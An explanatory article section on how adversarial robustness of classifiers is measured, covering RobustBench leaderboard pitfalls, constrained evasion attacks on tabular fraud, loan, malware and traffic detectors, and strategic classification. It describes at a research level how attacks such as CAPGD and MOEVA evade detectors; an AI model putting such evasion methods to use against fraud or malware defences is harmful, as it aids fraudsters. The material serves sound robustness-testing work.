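Synthetic training images may also distort the test. Pan, Tang and colleagues ask in *Rethinking RobustBench* whether some of the gains arise because these images closely resemble the test images. If so, those gains would not carry over to other photographs. The leaderboard marks entries that used extra data, but that mark alone isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

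### The budget used in training

A network's score also depends on the budget its designers trained it for. In the earlier example, weak features average ±0.2 in the two classes and a strong one averages ±1. Suppose a linear rule can use a hundred of the weak features and the strong one, and the classes are equally common. The best linear rule for an L∞ budget of ε weights each feature by the part of its average that the attacker can't remove, which is 0.2 − ε for the weak features and 1 − ε for the strong one.

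| Budget the rule is optimised for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 90.3% | 64.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.4% | 91.1% | 70.4% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 81.6% | 78.8% |

Each rule ranks first at its own budget. A leaderboard with a budget of 0.2 would put the third rule first by more than 8 points, although all three come from the same method and data. RobustBench reduces this problem by testing networks under the threat model they were trained for, but this puts defences designed for a range of budgets at a disadvantage.

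### Early stopping and tuning

Designers also decide when to stop training. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, meaning they keep improving on the training images while getting no better, or even worse, on new ones. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Amini and colleagues started from had 93.4% accuracy on attacked training images but only 73.9% on attacked test images. Early stopping keeps a version of the network from before its performance on new images declined. Croce and colleagues list it, along with extra data and averaging the weights over the course of training, among the improvements that distinguish the best entries from plain adversarial training. A new defence that uses early stopping should therefore be compared with a baseline that also uses it. Designers should choose the stopping point on separate images, because choosing it on the test images favours whichever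 version happens to suit those images.

MeanSparse lets us estimate how much such tuning can add. The method measures the mean and standard deviation of the values inside the network, then replaces every value within α standard deviations of the mean with the mean. This blocks small changes that an attacker could exploit. Amini and colleagues search for the α that gives the highest robust accuracy while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged.

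For the network above, accuracy under the first part of AutoAttack was highest at α = 0.20 on the training images and at α = 0.25 on the test images. The test result is 73.9% without MeanSparse, 74.5% with α chosen on the training images, and 74.7% with α chosen on the test images. Tuning on the test images would add about 0.2 points to a gain of about 0.7. The difference is nearly the same for a second network. It is small, but many neighbouring leaderboard entries are also separated by small gaps.

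MeanSparse leaves the network's parameters unchanged, so comparing the network with and without it holds data, size and training compute equal. Few pairs of entries are so well matched. However, the attack may be less effective against the version with MeanSparse, because replacing values by their mean also removes their gradient. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the method masks gradients, but report that it also helps against attacks that use no gradients, and that an attack adapted to it lowers accuracy only slightly. Adaptive attacks by a defence's own designers have often been too weak, so the unmodified network's 73.7% is the safer figure for the CIFAR-10 record.

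### The cost in clean accuracy

The table of linear rules also shows why robustness often reduces clean accuracy. The third rule ignores the hundred weak features because an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can neutralise them. Those features are informative on unaltered cases, so ignoring them lowers the rule's accuracy on those cases by more than 14 points. The distances between images suggest that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on the usual benchmarks, but no one has trained such a network.

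Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows how many points lower the adversarially trained networks' clean accuracy was on average.

| Ranking | Compared with the best ordinary network | Compared with the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 29.5 | 17.5 |
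| ImageNet, L∞ | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have newer architectures. It is still rough, since Bunzel found no published accuracy for about half of the architectures and used the figure for the most closely related one instead.

Designers can also trade between clean and robust accuracy. In the last stage of AdvXL's training, increasing the attack from one step to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%. Reporting only robust accuracy would hide that loss.

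Which network is preferable depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose attackers manipulate a share q of the images, and an ordinary network gets all of those wrong. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 99.5% clean accuracy, so it classifies 99.5% × (1 − q) of all images correctly. The leading robust network classifies 93.6% × (1 − q) + 75.3% × q correctly. The two are equal when q is about 7%, and the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes when attacks are rarer than that. On ImageNet, the break-even point is about 16%. This calculation requires both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and it treats all errors as equally serious, which is rarely true.

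### Sampling error and random seeds

A robust accuracy measured on a sample of images differs somewhat from the accuracy on all images of the same kind. If the true value is p and the sample contains n images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For a measured robust accuracy of 70%, this gives:

| Test images | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
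|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.45 points | 67.2% to 72.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | 69.1% to 70.9% |

Testing on ten times as many images makes the interval only about three times narrower. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and the ImageNet ranking uses 5,000. Smaller samples remain common because attacks on large networks take a lot of computation. For instance, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives accuracies for four ImageNet networks on 1,000 images. Differences of a point or two between those networks could easily be due to chance.

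Overlapping intervals don't prove that two networks are equally good, because both are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. The comparison depends only on the images that exactly one network gets right. If there are m such images and the networks are equally good, each image is like a coin toss, and one network's lead over the other has a standard deviation of √m images. McNemar's test is based on this idea.

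When the CIFAR-10 record rose from 70.7% to 71.1%, the new network led the old one by 38 images out of 10,000. That lead would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the two networks differed on fewer than about 376 images. If they differed on 1,000, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large, for either network, almost a quarter of the time. Papers rarely publish the number of images on which two networks differ, although anyone with both sets of results could count them.

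Training adds another source of chance, because the random seed determines a network's initial parameters and the order of its training images. The same method therefore gives a slightly different network with each seed. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) ran each of four methods with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points in robust accuracy under attacks that change only a few pixels. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports similar spreads under AutoAttack, such as 46.95% ± 0.54 on CIFAR-10.

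Someone who wants to use one particular network needs only the sampling error, but someone who claims that a training method is better has to train several networks with each method, using different seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is larger than many of the gains that papers report.

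Neither calculation accounts for a weak attack. The k-winners-take-all defence had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a 95% interval of less than one point in either direction, but a better attack reduced its accuracy to nearly zero.

### For and against a fixed leaderboard

The main argument for RobustBench is that its standard test exposes exaggerated claims, as AutoAttack has done for several published defences. Central testing also makes errors easier to correct. In May 2022, RobustBench's maintainers removed an unnecessary resizing step from the ImageNet ranking for random corruptions, such as blur, and the top two entries changed places. If each group had prepared its own images, such an error might have gone unnoticed.

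Years of competition on the same 10,000 images could also produce networks that work well only on those images. In 2021, Croce and colleagues tested the entries on other collections with the same classes. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually had higher robust accuracy on those collections too. This was before networks trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images took the lead.

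The case against a fixed leaderboard is that designers optimise for what it measures. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested ImageNet defences with black-box attacks, which have no access to the network's internals. The defence with the best AutoAttack score did worse against these attacks than other top defences. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and black-box attackers often craft their perturbations on ordinary networks. A fixed perturbation budget also rewards networks that hold up at exactly 8/255 but may fail at slightly larger perturbations. Some researchers therefore report more than the leaderboard requires. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, gives results at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255.

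These objections are reasons to use the leaderboard more narrowly. It helps expose defences that don't work and provides strong networks to compare with, but it doesn't reliably show which idea made a network more robust, because the entries differ in so many other ways. To find out, researchers have to train the old and new methods on the same architecture, with the same data, compute and budget, and with several seeds. Croce and colleagues add that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in use, because real attackers may not be limited to changes that are small in an Lp norm.

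## Which feature changes an attacker can really make

A limit on distance suits images fairly well because all pixels share one scale, each pixel can change without the others, and every combination of pixel values is still an image. In a loan record, the features have different scales, some can't change unless others do, and some combinations of values are impossible.

Take a loan of 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% interest a month. The amount, the monthly rate r and the number of months t determine the monthly instalment:

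$$\text{instalment} = \text{amount}\cdot\frac{r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}$$

This gives an instalment of 332.14 dollars. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,500 dollars but leaves the instalment unchanged, the record is inconsistent, because the instalment on 9,500 dollars is 315.54 dollars.

Categorical features cause a different problem. Programs usually store a category as a row of 0s with a single 1, which is called one-hot encoding. If Visa is (1, 0) and Mastercard is (0, 1), an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows (0.9, 0.1), which doesn't represent any real card. Switching from Visa to Mastercard changes both entries by 1, so no L∞ budget below 1 allows it.

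Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, work with four types of constraint:

| Constraint | Example in a loan record |
|---|---|
| Immutability | The applicant can't edit the credit bureau's data |
| Boundaries | Income can't be negative |
| Type | The number of accounts is a whole number |
| Relationships | Open accounts can't outnumber all accounts |

A perturbation is feasible if it respects all of these constraints. A distance limit can allow changes an attacker can't make, such as a small edit to somebody's credit history. It can also exclude changes an attacker can make easily, such as adding hundreds of harmless words to a spam email. Rescaling the features doesn't solve either problem.

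### Changing the object behind the features

Attackers rarely edit features directly. They edit a program, a message or network traffic, and the defender's software then calculates the features. Researchers call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of feature vectors the feature space.

One change to an object can alter many features. Suppose a connection consists of 10 packets of 100 bytes each. If the attacker adds a packet of 600 bytes, the packet count rises to 11, the total to 1,600 bytes and the average packet size to about 145 bytes. A feature-space attack might raise the total to 1,600 bytes and leave the other features unchanged, but no real connection could have that combination of values.

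The unintended changes are called side-effect features, a term that *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) credits to Pierazzi and colleagues. Pierazzi and colleagues also set out four conditions for a realistic attack: the attacker must be able to make the change, the object must keep its function, the change must survive preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. Success rates measured in feature space tend to be too high because attacks there don't have to meet these conditions.

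Side effects can also change which edit is best. Suppose one edit to a malicious app lowers its suspicion score by 3 but brings in another feature that raises it by 2, while a second edit lowers the score by 2 with no side effects. An attack that ignores side effects picks the first edit, even though it lowers the score by only 1 overall. *DroidBreaker* (2026), which attacks Android malware detectors, therefore includes side effects in its search.

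Working backwards from features to an object is often impossible, because feature extraction discards information. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes the usual way around this for Android malware. The attacker collects pieces of code from harmless apps, records which features each piece produces, and transplants them into the malicious app. The attacker therefore searches over real edits whose effects on the features are known. For text, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses a language model to paraphrase the malicious passage and calculates the features from the paraphrase.

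Attacks on real objects give the best evidence, but they need working malware or live traffic, and tools made for that kind of object. Researchers who study loans and payments usually have only a table of past records, so they attack the feature vectors and add constraints on which changes are allowed.

### Attacks that respect constraints

A gradient attack can take constraints into account through penalties. A penalty is zero if the record satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. For the rule about open accounts, it could be the number by which open accounts exceed all accounts. The attack then maximises

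$$\text{classification loss} \;-\; \text{sum of the penalties}.$$

An early attack of this kind, CPGD, rarely succeeded. Simonetto and colleagues improved it by adjusting the step size as Auto-PGD, the first part of AutoAttack, does, and called the result CAPGD. After every step, CAPGD also repairs the record by recalculating every feature that a formula determines, such as the instalment.

CAPGD starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. In a comparison on four datasets and five kinds of neural network, it succeeded on 6,597 records where two older gradient attacks had both failed. The older attacks succeeded on 132 and 3 records, and CAPGD succeeded on all of those too.

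Evolutionary search needs no gradient. MOEVA, the best-known attack of this type, keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects those that come closest to three goals: a wrong classification, a small change and no broken constraints. It is slower than CAPGD, but it also works on decision trees and can succeed under constraints that stop a gradient attack.

The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails. The table shows the accuracy of some of the networks under each attack at an L2 budget of 0.5.

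| Task and network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| Phishing addresses, TabNet | 93.4% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row shows that testing with a gradient attack alone can be very misleading. Even CAA can be too weak at its standard settings. Another botnet detector kept 94% accuracy when MOEVA ran for 100 generations, but its accuracy fell below 40% after 200 generations and to zero after 1,000.

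### TabularBench and TabAttackBench

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used CAA to build *TabularBench*, a leaderboard for tabular data. They trained more than 200 neural networks, with and without adversarial training and with several kinds of synthetic data. The leaderboard covers five tasks: loans, phishing addresses, botnet traffic, malware and survival in intensive care. The number of constraints ranges from 7 for malware to 360 for botnet traffic. An attack that produces an invalid record counts as a failure.

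Clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. On the loan data, the five types of network had clean accuracies between 66% and 70% after ordinary training, but robust accuracies between 0% and 54%. Robustness to unconstrained attacks was unrelated to robustness under constraints in these networks. Adversarial training usually helped, and raised one loan network's robust accuracy from 8% to 70%.

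It is premature to call the malware networks completely robust, as Simonetto and colleagues do. The networks all kept at least 92% accuracy, but the malware data has 24,222 features, which makes the search very hard, and the attack ran for the same 100 generations that were too few for the botnet detector.

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, measured how conspicuous the altered records were instead of writing constraints. They ran five attacks from image research on four kinds of classifier and 11 datasets. Besides the success rate, they recorded:

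- proximity, the L2 size of the change
- sparsity, the share of features changed
- deviation, the share of altered records that are statistical outliers
- sensitivity, the size of the changes relative to how much each feature normally varies

To find outliers, they used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. A height of 1.60 metres and a weight of 110 kilograms may each be fairly common, but together they are rare, so the distance is large.

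The L∞ attacks succeeded most often, but on census data nearly all the records they altered were outliers, compared with 20% to 46% for DeepFool. DeepFool is an L2 attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and moves the record towards the nearest decision boundary. He and colleagues found that it best balanced success with inconspicuous changes.

When they targeted neural networks, most of the attacks did not change the categories in the mixed datasets, but PGD changed about half of the category entries. He et al. suggest that PGD is better at searching across categories. Its random starting point is a simpler explanation. About half of the random shifts would push a zero entry below zero, and clipping would return it to zero. The other half would turn the zero into a fraction. The L∞ budget of 0.3 used for this comparison was too small for PGD to produce a different valid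 category.

An attacker may be unable to produce a record even if it looks normal. Changing an applicant's age from 34 to 36 creates no outlier, but the applicant can't make that change if the bank checks passports. TabAttackBench is therefore more useful for judging which attacks a data check might catch than for judging what an attacker can do.

### When the cases that matter are rare

TabularBench measures robust accuracy only on the class that attackers want to escape, such as phishing addresses. This makes sense, because phishers don't want harmless sites to be blocked. But the measure rewards classifiers that raise the alarm too often. Adversarial training raised one phishing detector's accuracy under attack from 11% to 92%, but its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was only 63% on unaltered addresses. Half of those addresses were legitimate, so the detector was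 blocking about 59% of the legitimate ones.

Ordinary accuracy can be misleadingly high when the class of interest is rare. Several of TabularBench's botnet detectors had 99.3% accuracy without detecting any botnet traffic, because only 0.7% of the connections came from botnets.

If 17 out of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent, a rule that never reports fraud is 99.83% accurate. A detector that catches 14 of the 17 and wrongly flags 100 honest payments is 98.97% accurate, so by accuracy it appears worse than the rule that catches nothing. The detector's recall, the share of frauds it catches, is 82%, and its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 14/114, or 12%. For the rule that never reports fraud, recall is zero and precision is undefined.

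Lowering the detector's threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it (PR-AUC) measures how well the detector ranks frauds above honest cases. One way to calculate the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each fraud.

For example, five payments might be ranked, from most to least suspicious, as fraud, honest, fraud, honest, honest. The precision is 1/1 at the first fraud and 2/3 at the second, so the area, which is the average of the two, is 0.83. If an attacker moves the second fraud to the bottom of the list, the precision there is 2/5 and the area falls to 0.70. Honest payments ranked below every fraud don't affect the area, however many there are.

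A random ranking has an area about equal to the share of payments that are fraudulent, so an area of 0.10 is far better than chance if that share is 0.17%, but worse than chance if it is 20%.

### One attack budget, three ways of testing

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested how much the treatment of constraints affects the result. They used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Constraints |
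|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, as the features are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts |
| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20% | Instalment formula, inequalities, valid categories |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories, ranges |

They trained three kinds of classifier: a neural network, XGBoost (a widely used method that adds up many decision trees) and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities of these two and a logistic regression. The main attack was CAPGD on the neural network, with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and ten steps. They compared three protocols:

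- Unconstrained: the attack may alter any feature within the budget.
- Filtered: the attack is the same, but the tester discards invalid records afterwards.
- Built in: the attack repairs the record after every step. A stricter version also uses a mask that blocks changes to features outside the attacker's control.

A feasible success is a valid altered record that changes the classifier's prediction. The table gives the number of feasible successes, averaged over three random seeds, and the PR-AUC.

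| Protocol | Loans: successes | PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: successes | PR-AUC | Sparkov: successes | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 |
| Unconstrained | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Filtered | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0 | 0.433 | 0 | 0.626 |
| Repair | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 | 17.0 | 0.440 |
| Repair and mask | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 | 13.0 | 0.501 |

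On the loans, the attack with filtering seems to have almost no effect on the network, with 3.7 feasible successes and a PR-AUC close to the one without an attack. With repair and the mask, the same budget gives 2,832.3 successes and a PR-AUC of 0.105. That PR-AUC is about half that of a random ranking, so the network tends to rank defaulters as safer than borrowers who repay.

Filtering is misleading because it tests whether an attack that ignores the constraints happens to satisfy them. In the example at the start of this section, a filter would reject the loan of 9,500 dollars with an instalment of 332.14 only because the attack program had not recalculated the instalment. When a borrower applies for 9,500 dollars, the lender's system calculates the instalment.

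The mask increased the number of successes on the loans, even though it gives the attacker fewer options. The attack changed roughly 2,830 predictions with or without the mask, but without it only 73% of the altered records were valid. The repair step mainly corrects the instalment, and the mask probably prevented other violations by freezing fields such as the number of open accounts. A perfect search would never do worse with more options, so the lower number of successes without the mask reflects a weakness of the attack.

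On IEEE-CIS, the mask had the opposite effect, cutting feasible successes from 93.7 to 4.3. Under the mask, which Zeng and colleagues describe as conservative, the attacker cannot change most of what the network relies on. On CCFD, filtering changed nothing because there were no constraints to break. The CCFD results are unreliable anyway, because the test set contained only about ten frauds.

The counts of successful attacks include predictions that changed in either direction, so they include good borrowers whom the attack turns into predicted defaulters, which no borrower would want. Also, with a budget of 0.1, the repair step always restores the original category, because that category's entry can't fall below 0.9 and no other entry can rise above 0.1. The attack therefore can't change a category, although a real fraudster can use another card or buy a different kind of product.

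### Rankings that depend on the filter

CAPGD can't attack XGBoost, which has no useful gradient, so Zeng and colleagues compared the three classifiers under Square Attack. The table shows PR-AUC, so higher is better.

| | IEEE-CIS, unconstrained | IEEE-CIS, filtered | Loans, unconstrained | Loans, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 | 0.179 | 0.360 |
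| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 | 0.139 | 0.367 |

Filtering reverses the whole ranking on IEEE-CIS. On the loan data, it puts the ensemble narrowly ahead of XGBoost, which had been first. XGBoost leads on the other two datasets with or without filtering.

A bank could thus choose a different classifier depending on the protocol, but neither ranking reflects a realistic attacker, because the Square Attack runs had no built-in constraints. On all three datasets with constraints, the neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores without an attack, so the filtered ranking may mostly show which classifier is best when nobody attacks. In a separate comparison that used repair and the mask, the ensemble's PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS was 0.030 and the neural network's was 0.412, although the ensemble ranked higher in the filtered results.

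The same comparison also tested defences. Adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC on all three datasets with constraints. The largest gain was on the loans dataset, from 0.105 to 0.316. Clipping unusually large or small values before classification didn't help on any of the three.

### Who controls a feature of network traffic

To build a mask, someone must decide which features the attacker controls. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) did this for five datasets used to train intrusion detectors. Directly controllable features, such as the number of bytes sent, depend only on the sender. Indirectly controllable features, such as the connection rate, summarise many connections, and the attacker can influence them over time. Uncontrollable features, such as the number of bytes received in reply, depend on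 the other side or the network.

Li allowed changes only to the features an attacker can directly control. Li crafted the attacks on an XGBoost classifier and tried them on other classifiers, including LightGBM, another tree method, and small open language models that read the features as text. The success rates are averages over budgets from 0.01 to 0.5.

| Dataset | Directly controllable features | Success against language models | Success against LightGBM |
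|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 of 41 | 28.6% | 32.0% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 of 41 | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 69.1% | 47.8% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 30.8% | 44.1% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 54.0% | 7.5% |

Neither kind of classifier is consistently safer, so a test on RT-IoT2022 alone would have been very misleading. However, the attacks came from a tree method, and attacking each classifier directly could produce different results.

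The mask excludes some impossible changes but still allows others, such as sending 10.4 packets or altering the total number of bytes without altering the average packet size. When Li rounded the altered values to whole numbers on NSL-KDD, the success rate hardly changed at small budgets but fell by 22% to 26% at budgets of 0.15 and above. Freezing the indirectly controllable features is also unrealistic, since an attacker who sends more packets will change some of them as a side effect. Some features, such as a connection's duration, are hard to classify because whether the attacker controls them depends on the setting.

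### Constraints are choices too

Checking more constraints makes a test more realistic, but doesn't guarantee that an attacker could make the changes it allows. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) requires non-negative values, whole packet and byte counts, fixed categories, and no more retransmitted bytes than total bytes, but acknowledges that an attacker may still be unable to produce the resulting traffic. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is less restrictive. It allows changes to every feature it uses, and lists this as a limitation.

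The constraints can be wrong. TabularBench takes the limits for each loan feature from the most extreme values in the training data, so one unusual applicant can widen them for everybody. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA, an attack that finds relationships between features automatically because they are hard to write down by hand. But a pattern in past records may be a coincidence. If no applicant under 25 happened to own a house, an automatic search could produce a rule that none ever will. The classifier looks safer than it is if the test includes a false constraint, or weaker if it omits a real one.

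Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, avoid a strict division into valid and invalid records. Their tool, AURORA, gives successful attacks less weight the further the altered records are from the originals, beyond a threshold:

$$\text{threshold} = 2\times(\text{number of categorical features}) + \text{sum of } |\text{median}| \text{ over the numerical features}$$

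Each categorical feature adds 2 to the threshold because switching a category changes two entries. This choice of threshold is debatable because it includes categorical features the attacker can't change, while a numerical feature with a median of zero adds nothing even if the attacker can change it freely.

These choices make results hard to compare. TabularBench and FraudBench both use Lending Club loans, but one version has 28 features and the other 63, with different constraints, so their scores can't be compared directly. A plain norm needs only one number and a stated scale, and anyone can apply it to any dataset. Also, if a certificate proves that no change within the norm budget alters the decision, that proof covers every feasible change within the budget.

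That advantage disappears when the evidence comes from attacks, as it does for most classifiers. An unconstrained attack that succeeds may have used changes that no real attacker could make, and one that fails is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can make large changes to a few features. Before relying on a classifier against fraud, a tester should therefore build the constraints into the attack, even if this makes the results less comparable. The unconstrained result is still worth reporting for comparison with other studies.

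Publishing the constraints as code lets others check and correct them. Testers can measure how much a doubtful constraint matters by running the attack with and without it. On IEEE-CIS, where the mask cut feasible successes from 93.7 to 4.3, the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether fraudsters can't influence the masked features. A bank could unmask these features one group at a time, starting with those it is least sure fraudsters can't influence. If removing a constraint lowers the success rate, the attack needs improving, because a good search does at least as well with fewer constraints.

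## When people change their own features to get a better decision

In Hardt and colleagues' example, parents buy books they won't read only if admission is worth the price. Strategic classification includes this comparison in its threat model.

The decision-maker publishes a rule h that returns +1 for a favourable decision and −1 for an unfavourable one. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), measured in the same units as the decision. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, assume that everybody chooses the change with the largest net gain, known as the best response:

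$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'}\,\big[\,h(x') - c(x,x')\,\big].$$

Moving from −1 (rejected) to +1 (accepted) is worth 2 to a person. A rejected person therefore changes their features only if they can get accepted at a cost of less than 2, and an accepted person changes nothing. The rule's accuracy is the share of people it classifies correctly after these changes.

Such a cost function implies a perturbation budget. Suppose a change costs t times the square of its L2 size. Nobody makes a change larger than √(2/t), because it would cost more than 2. A cost scale t of 2 gives a budget of 1, and a scale of 0.5 gives a budget of 2. People who can change their features at lower cost, or who want the decision more, have larger budgets.

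The setting still differs from a worst-case attack with the same budget. People move only towards the favourable decision, whereas a worst-case attacker also pushes good applicants into rejection. Some changes, such as earning more, can also alter a person's true class, but Levanon and Rosenfeld keep it fixed in their simulations.

### A bank with one threshold

Suppose a bank approves applicants whose credit score reaches a published threshold. Three applicants who would default have scores of 48, 53 and 57, and three who would repay have scores of 61, 66 and 72. Each applicant values the loan at 100 euros. Raising a score by one point costs 20 euros and does not make an applicant more likely to repay, so no applicant will pay for more than five points.

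| Threshold | Who raises their score | Correct decisions | Paid by applicants who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 to 60 | 5 of 6 | nothing |
| 63 | 61 to 63 | 6 of 6 | 40 euros |
| 65 | 61 to 65 | 6 of 6 | 80 euros |
| 68 | 66 to 68 | 5 of 6 | 40 euros |

A threshold of 60 would be perfect if nobody manipulated, but once the bank publishes it, the applicant with 57 manipulates and gets the loan. If the bank raises the threshold to 63, that applicant gives up because reaching it would cost 120 euros. The applicant with 61 pays 40 euros and gets the loan, so the bank now depends on a good applicant manipulating. At 68, the applicant with 61 gives up too, and the bank loses a good customer.

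If a worst-case attacker could move every score by five points in either direction, no threshold would give more than four correct decisions. Robust accuracy can therefore greatly understate how accurate a classifier is on people who act in their own interest.

The perfect result at 63 depends on everyone having the same costs. If the applicant with 57 could raise the score for 10 euros a point, that applicant could afford to reach 67, while the applicant with 61 would still stop at 66. The bad applicant could then reach every threshold that the good one could, so no threshold would give more than five correct decisions.

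### Simulated responses

Researchers can seldom watch people respond to a new rule, so they usually simulate the responses. They train a rule on existing records, calculate each test person's best response under an assumed cost function, and compare the decisions on the altered records with the original classes. Levanon and Rosenfeld did this with data on social network users (some of them spammers), credit card customers, card payments and firms in financial distress.

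Levanon and Rosenfeld compared a blind rule, trained as if nobody would manipulate their features, with a rule trained on the assumption that people would. Training the second rule resembles adversarial training, but uses each person's best response instead of the worst perturbation. A best response jumps from leaving features unchanged to changing them at the point where the change becomes worthwhile. This jump gives no useful gradient, so Levanon and Rosenfeld replaced it with a smooth curve.

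On the social network data, half of the users are spammers, so guessing gives 50%.

| Rule | Do users manipulate? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | 81% |
| Blind | Yes | about 54% |
| Expects manipulation, wrong cost function | Yes | about 69% at best, falling to 50% |
| Expects manipulation, right cost function | Yes | about 80% |

The rule with the wrong cost function came from the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues. In this experiment, it assumed a linear cost, which applies only when people move in one chosen direction. The simulated users faced a mixture of this cost and squared distance. The rule reached 69% when squared distance had almost no weight, but quickly dropped to 50% as that weight increased. The rule with the right cost function reached about 80% once the weight was at least 0.2.

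Levanon and Rosenfeld then used squared distance alone as the cost of changing features, multiplied by 0.5, 1 or 2. On every dataset and at every scale, the rule trained with the right cost clearly beat the blind rule and came close to the accuracy achieved without manipulation.

These scales allow very large changes. Levanon and Rosenfeld standardised the features and divided them by √d, where d is the number of features, so a distance of 1 corresponds to changing every feature by one standard deviation. An exact best response could include a change of that size even at the highest cost scale, and one twice as large at the lowest. The credit card features include age and past payments, which customers can't change. The card payment features are anonymous, so there is no way to judge how hard they would be to change.

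The sweep also leaves out small budgets, where the blind rule should do well, so it can't show how large the budget must be before a rule that anticipates manipulation does better. A better sweep would start with budgets too small for anyone to change their features, just as a robustness curve starts at ε = 0.

Simulated people, like attacks, can be too weak a test of a classifier. Levanon and Rosenfeld's method for calculating responses guarantees only a local optimum, so a simulated person may leave their features unchanged even when a larger change would leave them better off. A tester can check for this by calculating the distance to the decision boundary directly, which is easy for a linear rule.

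### When the same cost function trains and tests the rule

The recovery from 54% to 80% looks impressive, but much of it follows from the assumptions. Take a linear rule that accepts people with w·x + b ≥ 0, and suppose everyone can afford to move an L2 distance of B. That move can raise the score by at most B‖w‖₂. If the designer subtracts this amount from every score, people can get in exactly when

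$$w\cdot x + b - B\|w\|_2 \;\ge\; -B\|w\|_2 ,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w\cdot x + b \ge 0 .$$

The new rule accepts exactly the people the old one would have accepted without manipulation. If an experimenter gives everyone the same distance-based cost function and tells the designer what it is, the new rule should therefore recover nearly all the lost accuracy on any dataset. Such an experiment checks that the training procedure can find a suitable rule, but provides little evidence about how well that rule would work on real people.

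Levanon and Rosenfeld also used artificial data with two features to test the effect of wrong assumptions. In one test, manipulation cost only a quarter of what the designer had estimated. The rule based on that estimate was 74% accurate, compared with almost 100% for a rule based on the true cost. Training against the worst cost in a range around the estimate raised accuracy to 91%, but this range happened to include the true cost.

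In another test, people could change their features only along a curve, but the designer assumed they could change them freely. The resulting rule was 52% accurate, compared with 89% for the blind rule, which ignores manipulation. A wrong model of manipulation can reduce accuracy more than ignoring it would, so a tester should train the rule with one cost function and test it with several others, including some that vary from person to person.

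More recent work applies simulated responses to tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. They classify cases in a new table using labelled examples given as input, without further training. In *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) varied the share of manipulated cases instead of the cost. As the share grew, TabPFN, one of these networks, became less accurate and produced more false positives.

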